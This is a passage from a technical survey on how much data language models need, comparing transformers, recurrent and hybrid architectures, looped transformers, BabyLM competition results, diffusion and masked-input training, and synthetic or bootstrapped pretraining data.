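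Ordinary feedforward networks do even worse because they have separate weights for each position, which is much the same reason as in Li and colleagues' proof. They do poorly even when all tokens in an input point to the same place. With n examples and inputs of N tokens, each made up of d numbers, at least a fraction 1 − n/(Nd) of the variation in the answers stays unexplained. For 1,000 tokens of ten numbers each, 5,000 examples leave at least half the variation unexplained. Recurrent networks can learn this easier version efficiently because the first token already shows which value to keep.

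The proofs assume that the pointers are encoded conveniently and that training finds the best network of a given kind. Still, when Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained all three designs on the one-pointer task, the recurrent and feedforward networks needed many more examples as sequences grew. The transformer's trained attention weights closely matched those in the proof.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

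The theorems above are about the number of training examples. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares how well trained models of the two designs use examples in their input. The input contains pairs of x and y linked by a hidden rule, y = x·θ plus noise, and the model predicts each y before seeing it. Regret is the total amount by which the model's predictions are worse than the best possible ones, so a model that needs fewer examples to work out θ has lower regret.

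In its simplest form, attention gives equal weight to every example in a window, while the simplest state-space model gives recent examples more weight. Neither can adjust its weights as examples accumulate. With equal weights, a long window gives the first few examples too little weight when they are all the model has, and a short window later discards useful examples. Weights that decrease gradually with an example's age are the best compromise, even though θ never changes. Over long inputs, attention's regret is at least 15 percent higher than the state-space model's.

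Full models can adjust their weights, but the same biases remain. Arda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on two prediction tasks. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret on the task where equal weights were best, while the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret on the task that favoured recent examples.

They then chose starting parameters that pushed each model towards the pattern it normally tends not to learn, which largely closed both gaps. So both models could represent either pattern, but from random parameters each learned one more easily than the other. Choosing better starting parameters might therefore reduce the number of examples an architecture needs, without replacing the architecture.

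On other tasks, the designs differed in how much memory or width they needed. When responses arrived 16 steps late, the smallest transformer that reached a target score used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did. Attention had the advantage when the model had to find an earlier item by its label. In theory, the width attention needs grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, while the width a state-space model needs grows almost in proportion to the number of labels. As the number of labels rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

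Attention therefore suits data in which the relevant item could be anywhere and the input indicates where to look, as when a term was defined many pages earlier. Recurrence suits data in which a small amount of information changes step by step, such as the score in a game. Many activities need both. Debugging a program, for example, requires following a variable as it changes and finding its definition.

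### How much written steps help

Chain of thought partly makes up for the transformer's weakness at step-by-step updates. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, analysed a version of parity in which only k of the n input bits count and the network must discover which. If the first, second and fourth bits count, the answer for 0 1 0 1 0 is 0, and the written steps are the running parities 0, 1 and 0.

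Without the steps, no single bit gives any information about the answer, and neither do any two of the three relevant bits together. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal until it reaches the right combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with k. With the steps, each new total depends only on the previous total and one more bit. That bit is correlated with the next token, so training can find it, and attention then concentrates on it.

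Wen and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can represent the answer without written steps. But if training has limited memory and makes a fixed number of passes over the data, learning it that way takes a number of examples exponential in k. With written steps, the number is almost proportional to n. Their experiments with 30 bits showed the same contrast.

The exponential requirement comes from how the network learns, since the data contain enough information. Each random example rules out about half the wrong combinations, so a learner that could check every combination would need only a little over 30 examples for 30 bits.

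A general result supports this distinction. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that the worst-case number of examples for an idealized transformer with W parameters and L layers grows roughly as LW log(TW), where T is the input length. With training on written steps, T becomes the combined length of the input and the steps, which hardly changes the number of examples. Their analysis assumes that training always finds a network that fits the data. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by making a good solution easier to find.

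In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They derive an upper limit on the transformer's error that grows linearly with the length of a parity problem when the transformer writes out the steps, and exponentially when it does not. But the limit is very loose. For one 20-bit problem, the fully proven version is informative only with at least about 2 billion examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

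In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, the transformer could not learn the task from final answers alone, but it could when the totals were written after the list. It still needed far more examples than the LSTM needed in its own best format. The transformer also shared less of what it learned between list lengths in this format than in any other, so the written steps did not teach it a general procedure.

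In these experiments, the training data supplied the intermediate steps, and the networks trained on final answers had no chance to write any. Reinforcement learning can let a model discover useful steps itself, but these results do not show how many attempts that would take.

### Why language may be different

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained small networks from random parameters on one task at a time, whereas a large language model has already seen many examples of arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary text also rarely resembles their tasks. For example, a novelist might mention that a character is now in the kitchen, so the reader doesn't have to reconstruct every earlier movement. Merrill and colleagues say only that the hardest kinds of state tracking "could conceivably" occur within next-token prediction.

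A suitable bias may also help less as data grows. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that training a transformer on artificial sequences first could give it useful biases for language, but that these biases helped less when more natural text followed. A large advantage on a few thousand examples could therefore be much smaller after trillions of tokens.

However, experiments on natural text can miss real differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) argues that ordinary text contains too few clear examples of reasoning for a fair test. Pretraining on 100 billion tokens did not teach models even two-step reasoning, so no architecture could show an advantage at it. On artificial tasks that focus on one skill, one architecture can score 90 percent while another scores 5 percent.

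A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), found that average scores on standard benchmarks can hide differences in retrieval between models of the same size. These differences appeared after adding only 500 tokens of background text. It also found that pretraining loss is a poor indicator of such skills. Two architectures could therefore need the same amount of text to reach a given loss but very different numbers of examples to learn a particular skill.

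## Other architectures trained on the same text

Changing the architecture can cut the number of examples a network needs by a factor of hundreds or more on artificial tasks, but the measured savings on ordinary text are much smaller. Whether these savings could ever close the gap in data efficiency between models and people depends largely on whether they grow with the amount of data.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

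In the Chinchilla law, the extra loss from limited data is B/D^β. A better architecture could lower this curve by reducing B, as better training recipes can. It could also make the curve steeper by raising β.

Reducing B by a factor of c cuts data needs by a constant factor of c^(1/β). Suppose instead that the exponent rises from β to β′ and the two curves meet at D₀ tokens. The new architecture then matches a transformer trained on D tokens with less data by a factor of

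$$\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{1-\beta/\beta'}$$

which keeps growing with D. The next table uses the refitted β of 0.366 and curves that meet at 100 million tokens.

| Change | Saving against a transformer trained on 1 billion tokens | Saving against one trained on 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| B halved | 6.6 times | 6.6 times |
| β raised to 0.5 | 1.9 times | 24 times |
| β doubled | 3.2 times | 390 times |

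Getting the same performance from 200 million tokens, roughly a person's lifetime total, as from 15 trillion requires a 75,000-fold saving in data. A constant shift would have to cut the data term to about 1/61 of its present value at every dataset size, far more than any known change achieves. A steeper curve is therefore more plausible, but the saving depends on where it meets the present curve. Even with the exponent β doubled, the curves would have to meet at about 2,700 tokens for the saving to reach 75,000-fold.

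Such an architecture would already be far ahead of transformers on small datasets. With 10 million tokens, its data term would equal that of a transformer trained on about 37 billion. Researchers could notice this advantage without a huge dataset, though the architecture might need a huge model or a great deal of computation to achieve it.

### What the transformer gained over older recurrent networks

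Early evidence suggested that a better architecture lowers error without changing how fast it falls as data grows. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported this in 2017 for translation, language, images and speech. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but did worse on later tokens, where there was more context to use. In 2022, Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale.

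Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that loss fell faster with added computation for transformers than for LSTMs. They compared the lowest loss each architecture reached with a given amount of computation, not a given amount of data. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

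An architecture can change the slope, and in this case the transformer has the steeper curve. Later refinements to the transformer, such as newer ways of encoding position, hardly changed its slope. A version without them had an exponent of 0.089.

The saving in data is smaller than the saving in computation. If model size and data grow in proportion, computation grows with the square of the data, so using 29 times less computation means using about five times fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and estimate that the move to transformers, together with the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and data, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1,300. By the same conversion, the data needed fell by a factor of about 36.

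This extrapolation covers a huge range of computation and is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Changing that gap by 25 percent moves the estimate of all algorithmic progress since 2012 from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 36,000-fold. The comparison also used a plain, single-layer LSTM. Two layers did worse, but researchers have worked far less on how to scale LSTMs than on how to scale transformers, and better settings might narrow the difference.

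### Modern recurrent networks

The xLSTM is an improved LSTM that can process all positions of a training text in parallel, as a transformer does. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) also compared loss at equal computation, using 672 training runs of xLSTMs and transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget, but the slopes were almost the same, with exponents of 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer at the usual ratio of data to parameters. The older LSTM's shallow slope is therefore probably not a property of recurrence in general.

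Much of this advantage comes from needing less computation. Attention compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while an xLSTM's grows only in proportion to the length. An xLSTM can therefore have more parameters for the same amount of computation. Beck and colleagues found that the best models of both kinds trained on similar numbers of tokens, and that their losses lay close to a single curve when plotted against model size. This is good evidence that xLSTMs need less computation, but weak evidence that they need less data.

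### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) notes that hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, often match or beat pure transformers while using relatively few attention layers. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use this design, and developers have trained hybrids on up to 36 trillion tokens.

The comparison by Merrill and colleagues is the most useful for data efficiency, because they trained both architectures on the same text. Their 7-billion-parameter hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49 percent fewer to match Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By these two measures, the hybrid was about 1.5 and 2 times as data-efficient.

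The advantage was less consistent on other tests. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. After midtraining, it led in all four areas. On a test of retrieving information from inputs of 64,000 tokens, the final hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. However, the final hybrid also handled position information differently, and it scored 76.9 when it used the same method as Olmo 3.

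Merrill and colleagues tested whether the curve had become steeper by training a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All three used the same text, optimizer and number of tokens per parameter. The fitted data exponents were 0.213 for the transformer, 0.219 for the hybrid and 0.227 for the recurrent network, and these differences were within the statistical uncertainty.

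When they assumed a shared exponent of 0.22, the hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, a clear difference. That reduction of 12 percent corresponds to

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$$

times less data. It would take about 12 improvements of this size, each adding fully to the last, to save data a thousandfold, and about 20 to save it 75,000-fold.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's advantage grows with model size. The transformer would need 1.3 times as much data as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. This projection uses a different scaling exponent for each architecture, although the data do not show that the exponents differ, and it extrapolates far beyond the model sizes they trained. By the same method, the purely recurrent network would need about 20 percent more data than the transformer at 1 billion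 parameters, but at 70 billion the transformer would need 1.7 times as much data as the recurrent network.

Recurrent layers do not seem able to replace attention entirely. The 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* found that they are good at storing knowledge and handling very short contexts, but learn to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back far more slowly than attention does. Even much longer training is unlikely to close this gap. If so, hybrids of the two work because each kind of layer is good at learning different things, and the savings in memory and computation are a secondary benefit.

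### Why greater expressive power might only shift the curve

Merrill and colleagues have a theory of why the hybrid lowers the curve without steepening it. It builds on an earlier model that treats language as very many separate tasks, some common and most rare. The frequency of the k-th most common task is proportional to 1/k^(a+1), where a is a positive constant. Once a network has seen T examples of a task, it learns the task and its loss on that task drops.

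After D tokens, the network has learned roughly the first (D/T)^(1/(a+1)) tasks. The tasks it has not learned make up a share of the text proportional to

$$\left(\frac{T}{D}\right)^{a/(a+1)}$$

The exponent depends only on how common the tasks are, which is a property of the text. The architecture affects T. A network that can represent the solution to a task can learn a short general procedure, while one that cannot has to memorize many separate cases, which takes more examples.

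An architecture that can represent more tasks might reduce the data needed only slightly overall. Suppose a transformer cannot represent one task in ten and needs 100 times as many examples for each of those. With an exponent of 0.22, this raises the data term by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 100^0.22, or 1.18. An architecture that could represent every task would then reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 2.1, close to the reduction measured for the hybrid. For a thousandfold reduction, it would have to learn almost every task from a thousandth as many examples.

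The theory assumes that the number of examples a network needs to learn one task doesn't depend on which other tasks it has learned. But people often use one skill to learn another. If an architecture did this much better than a transformer, the theory's conclusion might not apply to it, and its curve might be steeper. None of these comparisons on natural text has found such an architecture.

### Looped transformers

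In a looped transformer, if h is the network's internal representation of the text and F is the group of layers it reuses, each step computes

$$h^{(r)}=F\left(h^{(r-1)}\right)$$

for r from 1 to R. Besides adding computation with almost no new parameters, looping gives a network more depth for step-by-step updates.

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tested recursive transformers trained on 10 million and 100 million words, with ten passes over the data. They averaged scores on three tests: picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, judging which properties belong to which things, and predicting a missing final word.

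| Training words | Best standard transformer | Best looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 45.1 percent (29 million parameters) | 45.8 percent (28 million parameters, 16 steps) |
| 100 million | 63.5 percent (1.2 billion parameters) | 63.9 percent (404 million parameters, 24 steps) |

The standard model gained 18.4 points from ten times as much data. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the data, the looped model's gains equal what the standard model would get from only about 10 percent more data at the smaller size and 6 percent more at the larger one.

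Besides looping the model, Gülbahar and colleagues compressed its embeddings, which account for much of a small model's parameters. Without the compression, the looped model scored 44.9 percent after training on 10 million words, no better than an ordinary transformer. In another set of runs, more looping raised the score only up to 16 steps, after which it fell slightly.

Still, looping was a better use of extra computation than more passes over the data. When Gülbahar and colleagues gave the standard models the same amount of computation through extra passes, the models' scores fell. However, they did not retune every setting for each model, and stronger weight decay might have prevented some of the decline. Q Labs obtained much larger savings on molecules by combining looping with ensembles, so the value of looping may depend on the rest of the training method.

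### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition, organized by Wilcox and colleagues, is a natural place to look for an architecture that learns much more from the same amount of text. Its main track, Strict, allows 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Entrants can use any architecture and assemble their own training text. Since 2025, they have been limited to about ten passes over that text, partly because a child does not hear the same sentence dozens of times and partly because groups with more computing power had gained an advantage from extra passes.

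The winning BabyLM designs have mostly been transformers with changes to the training objective. Wilcox and colleagues report that the 2023 winner was LTG-BERT, which is based on BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT, which combines this task with ordinary next-token prediction, won both text tracks in 2024. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues used GPT-BERT as a baseline for the next round. They report these average scores on language tasks:

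| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in a simple way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Best version of GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winner of the 2025 track | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better on 10 million words than GPT-2 did on 100 million, a data saving of more than tenfold on these tests. The two models also differed in their settings, and the organizers describe their GPT-2 baseline as naive, so a well-tuned GPT-2 would probably narrow the difference. Training on filling in hidden words cannot explain all of the difference, because a GPT-BERT that spent 94 percent of its training on next-token prediction still scored 56.1 on 10 million words.

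Progress slowed after that. The 2025 winner on 10 million words focuses its training on hidden words that are hard to predict, and it beat GPT-BERT by one point. The winner on 100 million words, a diffusion model that reconstructs text with many words hidden, fell well short of GPT-BERT. In a later comparison on five tests, the largest of the looped models averaged 59.9 percent after training on 100 million words, while a GPT-BERT trained mainly on next-token prediction averaged 58.2.

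*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Chinese. Eighteen teams entered, and the two best systems both read text in both directions, as BERT does. None of these contests has produced a design with anything close to the advantage that a human-like learner would need. Because they limit the number of passes over the training text, the contests would also miss an architecture that needs a great deal of computation to learn from little text.

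### Grammar compared with other abilities

The results depend heavily on the ability tested. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words chose the grammatical sentence in a pair about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama models of that size train on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, every BabyLM entry did worse than both Llama and people.

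Two other abilities were weaker still. Models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognizing when a speaker breaks conversational norms, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. The organizers considered testing models with examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little data could not reliably learn from them. Earlier research found that the attention patterns behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, more than the competition allows.

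Grammar is especially relevant to this debate because many linguists have argued that children's input is too limited to explain what they learn. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front, which gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", or move the "is" of the main clause. Simple sentences fit both rules, yet children learn the correct one. These linguists conclude that children must be born with a preference for it.

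Researchers can test this conclusion with a neural network that lacks such a built-in preference. If the network learns the rule from as many words of text as a child encounters, the rule is learnable in principle without inborn grammar, though children may still learn it another way. Wilcox and colleagues point out that large commercial models are unsuitable for this test because they may have been trained on thousands of times more examples than a child hears, and perhaps even on linguistics textbooks that explain the rule.

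*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) presents PoSH-Bench, which tests several such rules under the same conditions. Its training sets range from 10 to 100 million words. At most of these sizes, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, and simple written English represents the books and media that children encounter. The benchmark also includes two versions of the child-directed speech, matched in number of sentences, to isolate the effect of direct examples of a rule. Comparing them can show whether a model learns a rule because the text demonstrates it or infers it from related sentences, which requires a suitable inductive bias.

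### What failed on small datasets

Curriculum learning, which presents text in a planned order, usually from simple to difficult, has been the most popular approach in BabyLM but not one of the most effective. Charpentier and colleagues found this again in 2025. Children hear simpler speech when they are younger, but copying that order has not given models much of children's efficiency.

Adding images has not helped either. No entry beat the organizers' image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks, compared with 55.8 for the better baseline. That baseline scored about the same as the simple GPT-2 trained on text. The competition is a poor test of what a child gains from vision, because entrants had to use image features from a fixed network and half of the word budget went to captions.

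Training models through conversation has had mixed results. One BabyLM track allowed a larger model to correct or grade a smaller model's writing. The track's 2025 winner used a Llama model to score the smaller model's stories and reached 54.4 on language tasks, slightly above the track's baseline but well below GPT-BERT. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in this track outperformed those in the Strict track, and the organizers have since merged the two tracks.

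*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained mainly on dialogue and then with rewards meant to imitate a child's feedback. The best scored 56 percent at choosing grammatical sentences, compared with 72 for the baseline and 50 for guessing. The models were better than the baseline at keeping track of which objects were in which box, scoring 36 percent to its 28.

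## Other training objectives and generated data

Many of the most successful BabyLM entries kept the transformer and changed what it was trained to predict. Next-token prediction on raw text may therefore miss information that the same network could learn. Researchers have tried to capture this information by hiding random tokens and by training on text that a model generates. Some have also trained networks on artificial patterns before natural text.

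### Predicting hidden tokens

A masked-diffusion language model learns to restore text in which some tokens are missing. For each training text, the program picks a masking ratio r at random between 0 and 1, then blanks out each token with probability r. The network predicts the missing tokens from all the visible tokens on both sides of each blank. If the text is "so long and thanks for all" and the program blanks out "long", "for" and "all", the network's input is "so _ and thanks _ _". On the next pass over the data, the blanks are in different places.

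Training minimizes the average of

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks}}-\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

over random choices of r and of the blanks. Here x̃ is the text with its blanks, and x_i is a missing token. Dividing by r stops heavily masked texts from dominating just because they have more blanks.

To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and predicts what goes in each one. It keeps some of the predictions, blanks out the rest, and predicts those again until the text is complete.

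The network can be an ordinary transformer, except that each position can also draw on later positions. It gets more distinct prediction tasks from the same text. Six tokens can be blanked out in 2⁶ = 64 patterns, while next-token prediction repeats the same six predictions on every pass.

### When diffusion overtakes next-token prediction

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens and a single compute-optimal pass, diffusion did much worse, with a loss of 10.65 compared with 7.07 for next-token prediction. But the next-token models reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting.

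The computation at which diffusion catches up grows steeply with the amount of unique data, U:

$$C_{\text{crit}}\propto U^{2.174}$$

Doubling the data therefore raises the crossover point about 4.5-fold. For 100 million tokens, the fitted line puts it at about 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 16,000 times the computation for a single pass at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For 10 trillion tokens, the line puts it at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, about 90,000 times the computation used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. This last estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that diffusion would not help a developer who already has trillions of tokens.

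Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern with larger datasets. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, and varied how many of them were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model with 1.5 billion. The diffusion model overtook the next-token model earlier in training when the models were larger, and later when the dataset was larger or better. With much more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, it did not do so before training ended.

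Code is a useful test because some programming languages have only about 10 billion tokens of good data. After about 150 passes over that much text, mostly Python, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters beat its next-token counterpart on several programming benchmarks.

Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation as standard left-to-right models to reach their full potential, and 16 to 4,700 times as much to produce an answer, depending on its length. They call the left-to-right approach "a legendary local optimum" because it uses hardware so well. Their alternative is still a transformer and differs mainly in its training objective.

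### Weakly regularized baselines

Both comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for the next-token models, although Kim and colleagues had found that the best value for repeated data can be about 30 times higher. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both kinds of model. These are the losses for 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
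|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger regularization helped both models, and diffusion's advantage disappeared. Diffusion's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the last row does not show that diffusion is worse. The two kinds of model were also close at 140 and 664 million parameters.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion using benchmarks. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One variant kept next-token prediction but put diffusion-style blanks in the input. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

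| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8 percent |
| Next-token prediction with blanks in the input | 48.0 percent |
| Diffusion | 48.1 percent |
| Next-token prediction with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 percent |
| Next-token prediction with 10 percent dropout | 51.3 percent |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, masking explains nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and simpler kinds of regularization do better than either masking or diffusion. But Ni and colleagues found that masking helped next-token models without closing the gap with diffusion, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that it did not help at all. One possible reason for the different results is that Gao and colleagues drew a new masking ratio for every text, as diffusion does, while Ni and colleagues kept the ratio fixed throughout a run.

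Prabhudesai and colleagues nearly closed the gap another way, by training a next-token model on each text in 16 different orders. The result supports their view that diffusion benefits from predicting tokens in many orders. Reordering could also be another form of regularization, since a model that sees the tokens in a new order cannot rely on a memorized sequence. Their experiment did not include strong weight decay, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

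### What masking adds to strong weight decay

Xu and colleagues measured how much masking helps a next-token model that already has well-tuned weight decay. In their method, masked-input regularization, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the clean text x and once from a copy x̃ with random blanks:

$$L=L_{\text{next}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Training takes more compute because the network processes every text twice, but the finished model works like any other next-token model.

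On 100 million tokens, masking lowered the loss by only 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters. For a model with 1.4 billion, it lowered the loss by 0.030, from 3.347 to 3.317, and all five repeated runs improved. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, the same recipe without masking would need 1.28 to 1.34 times as much data to match it. Much of the threefold advantage that Ni and colleagues reported for diffusion therefore probably came from comparing it with a poorly regularized model.

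The remaining gain seems to come from reducing memorization. A model with many parameters can recognize a training passage from an unusual detail, such as a rare name, and recall what came next. Random masking often hides that detail, so the model has to learn patterns that also work elsewhere. Masking helped most where the next token was common but the text before it was odd, for example after broken words or a mixture of scripts.

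The effect on benchmarks is less clear. Accuracy rose most on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45.1 to 55.3 percent. But the first score is worse than guessing, so the model may simply have lost a bias towards one answer. On science questions, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 60.0 percent.

Diffusion and masking use only the original dataset, so their gains come entirely from using it better. Gains from generated text are harder to classify, because the model that generates it may add information that is not in the dataset.

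### Rewriting text with an outside model

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48, although the rewrites did not resemble that text.

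When the researchers joined all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, the data multiplier rose to 1.64. They suspect that recovering a detailed original from vaguer rewrites is more useful training than the reverse. The multiplier reached 1.80 when they instead split each original into pieces and had Llama write a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next.

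These multipliers are based only on the 200 million tokens given to the small model. Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its rewrites can pass on some of what it learned. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that this does not fully explain the gains. If the rewrites only made up for a student model's weakness, the researchers would expect a stronger student to gain less, but a student with five times as many parameters gained more from the same rewrites.

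Llama's rewrites also lowered the loss that an ensemble approaches as it grows, by at least 0.12, while text generated by a copy of the small model did not. This shows that rewriting provides a benefit that ensembling does not, but the same result would be expected if Llama supplied outside knowledge. A cleaner test would use a generator trained only on the same dataset.

### Generating text from the dataset alone

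Like distillation from a model trained on the same text, such a generator cannot add information to the dataset, but it can make the existing information easier to learn. For example, a worked solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem statement, but a student usually learns more from seeing both than from seeing the problem alone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, looked for such information in the connections between documents. A research paper and the program that implements it have a lot in common, but ordinary pretraining treats them as unrelated texts. Their method has three steps:

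1. Convert every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pair documents whose lists are similar.
2. Take a model pretrained on the dataset and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Run this generator on documents from the dataset, then train a new model from scratch on the real and generated text together.

Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, one generated document discussed espresso machines and beans, and another compared the city's coffee with New York's. Yang and colleagues explain this by assuming that related documents d₁ and d₂ share an underlying concept c:

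$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc$$

To write the second document, the generator has to infer the concept from the first and express it differently. Ordinary pretraining never requires that inference across documents.

The experiments used a transformer with 3 billion parameters. The baseline made 20 passes over the real text. The new method replaced some of those passes with generated text, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. A third model had access to much more real text, with 200 billion unique tokens in the smaller experiment and 482 billion in the larger one. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

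| Unique tokens | Measure | Repeated text | With generated text | With more real text | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Average accuracy | 47.7 percent | 50.0 percent | 53.2 percent | 42 percent |
| 10 billion | Perplexity on web text | 5.74 | 5.21 | 4.72 | 52 percent |
| 50 billion | Average accuracy | 55.4 percent | 56.2 percent | 57.1 percent | 48 percent |
| 50 billion | Perplexity on web text | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.39 | 17 percent |

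A later thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters recovered 58 percent of the gain that 20 times more unique data would give. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the data, recovering 42 percent of that gain is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much data, and recovering 58 percent to about 5.7 times. The larger experiment recovered a low share of the gain in perplexity, which is a reason for caution, although the perplexity differences are small.

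In the smaller experiment, 15.1 percent of generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 percent of real ones. When the generator was trained on 50 billion tokens, its error rate fell to 8.7 percent, and the share of documents unrelated to their source fell from 25.6 to 7.8 percent. The method may therefore work better with larger datasets, and it probably needs a fairly capable model to work at all.

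Almost all of this gain comes from using the dataset better. Yang and colleagues did take the small model that found the related documents from elsewhere, but it was used only to identify related pairs, so it probably added little knowledge. A more serious weakness is that all the models used the same training settings, which were not tuned separately for 20 passes over the same text. Better regularization might have improved the baseline, as it did in the comparisons with diffusion.

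Yang and colleagues attribute the need for generated text to the transformer's "poor inductive bias". A transformer trained on the statement "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, and they imagine an architecture that would connect two related documents after reading them separately. If they are right, this inefficiency is a limit of the architecture. But they did not test another architecture, and the training objective could be equally responsible, since it never requires the model to predict one document from another. Their results show that a transformer can learn more from the same text when the training data include that task.

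### Training on artificial patterns first

Pre-pretraining means training a network on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. The sequences contain no facts about language or the world. Researchers hope the network will learn general skills from them, such as working out a rule from examples, that it would otherwise have to learn from text.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated data from 12-by-12 grids of cells that change step by step. Each cell has one of ten values. A small neural network with random parameters calculates a cell's next value from the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers turned each block of four cells into one token and wrote out successive grids as a sequence. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too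 predictable.

Every sequence has its own rule, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next grid, much as a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt.

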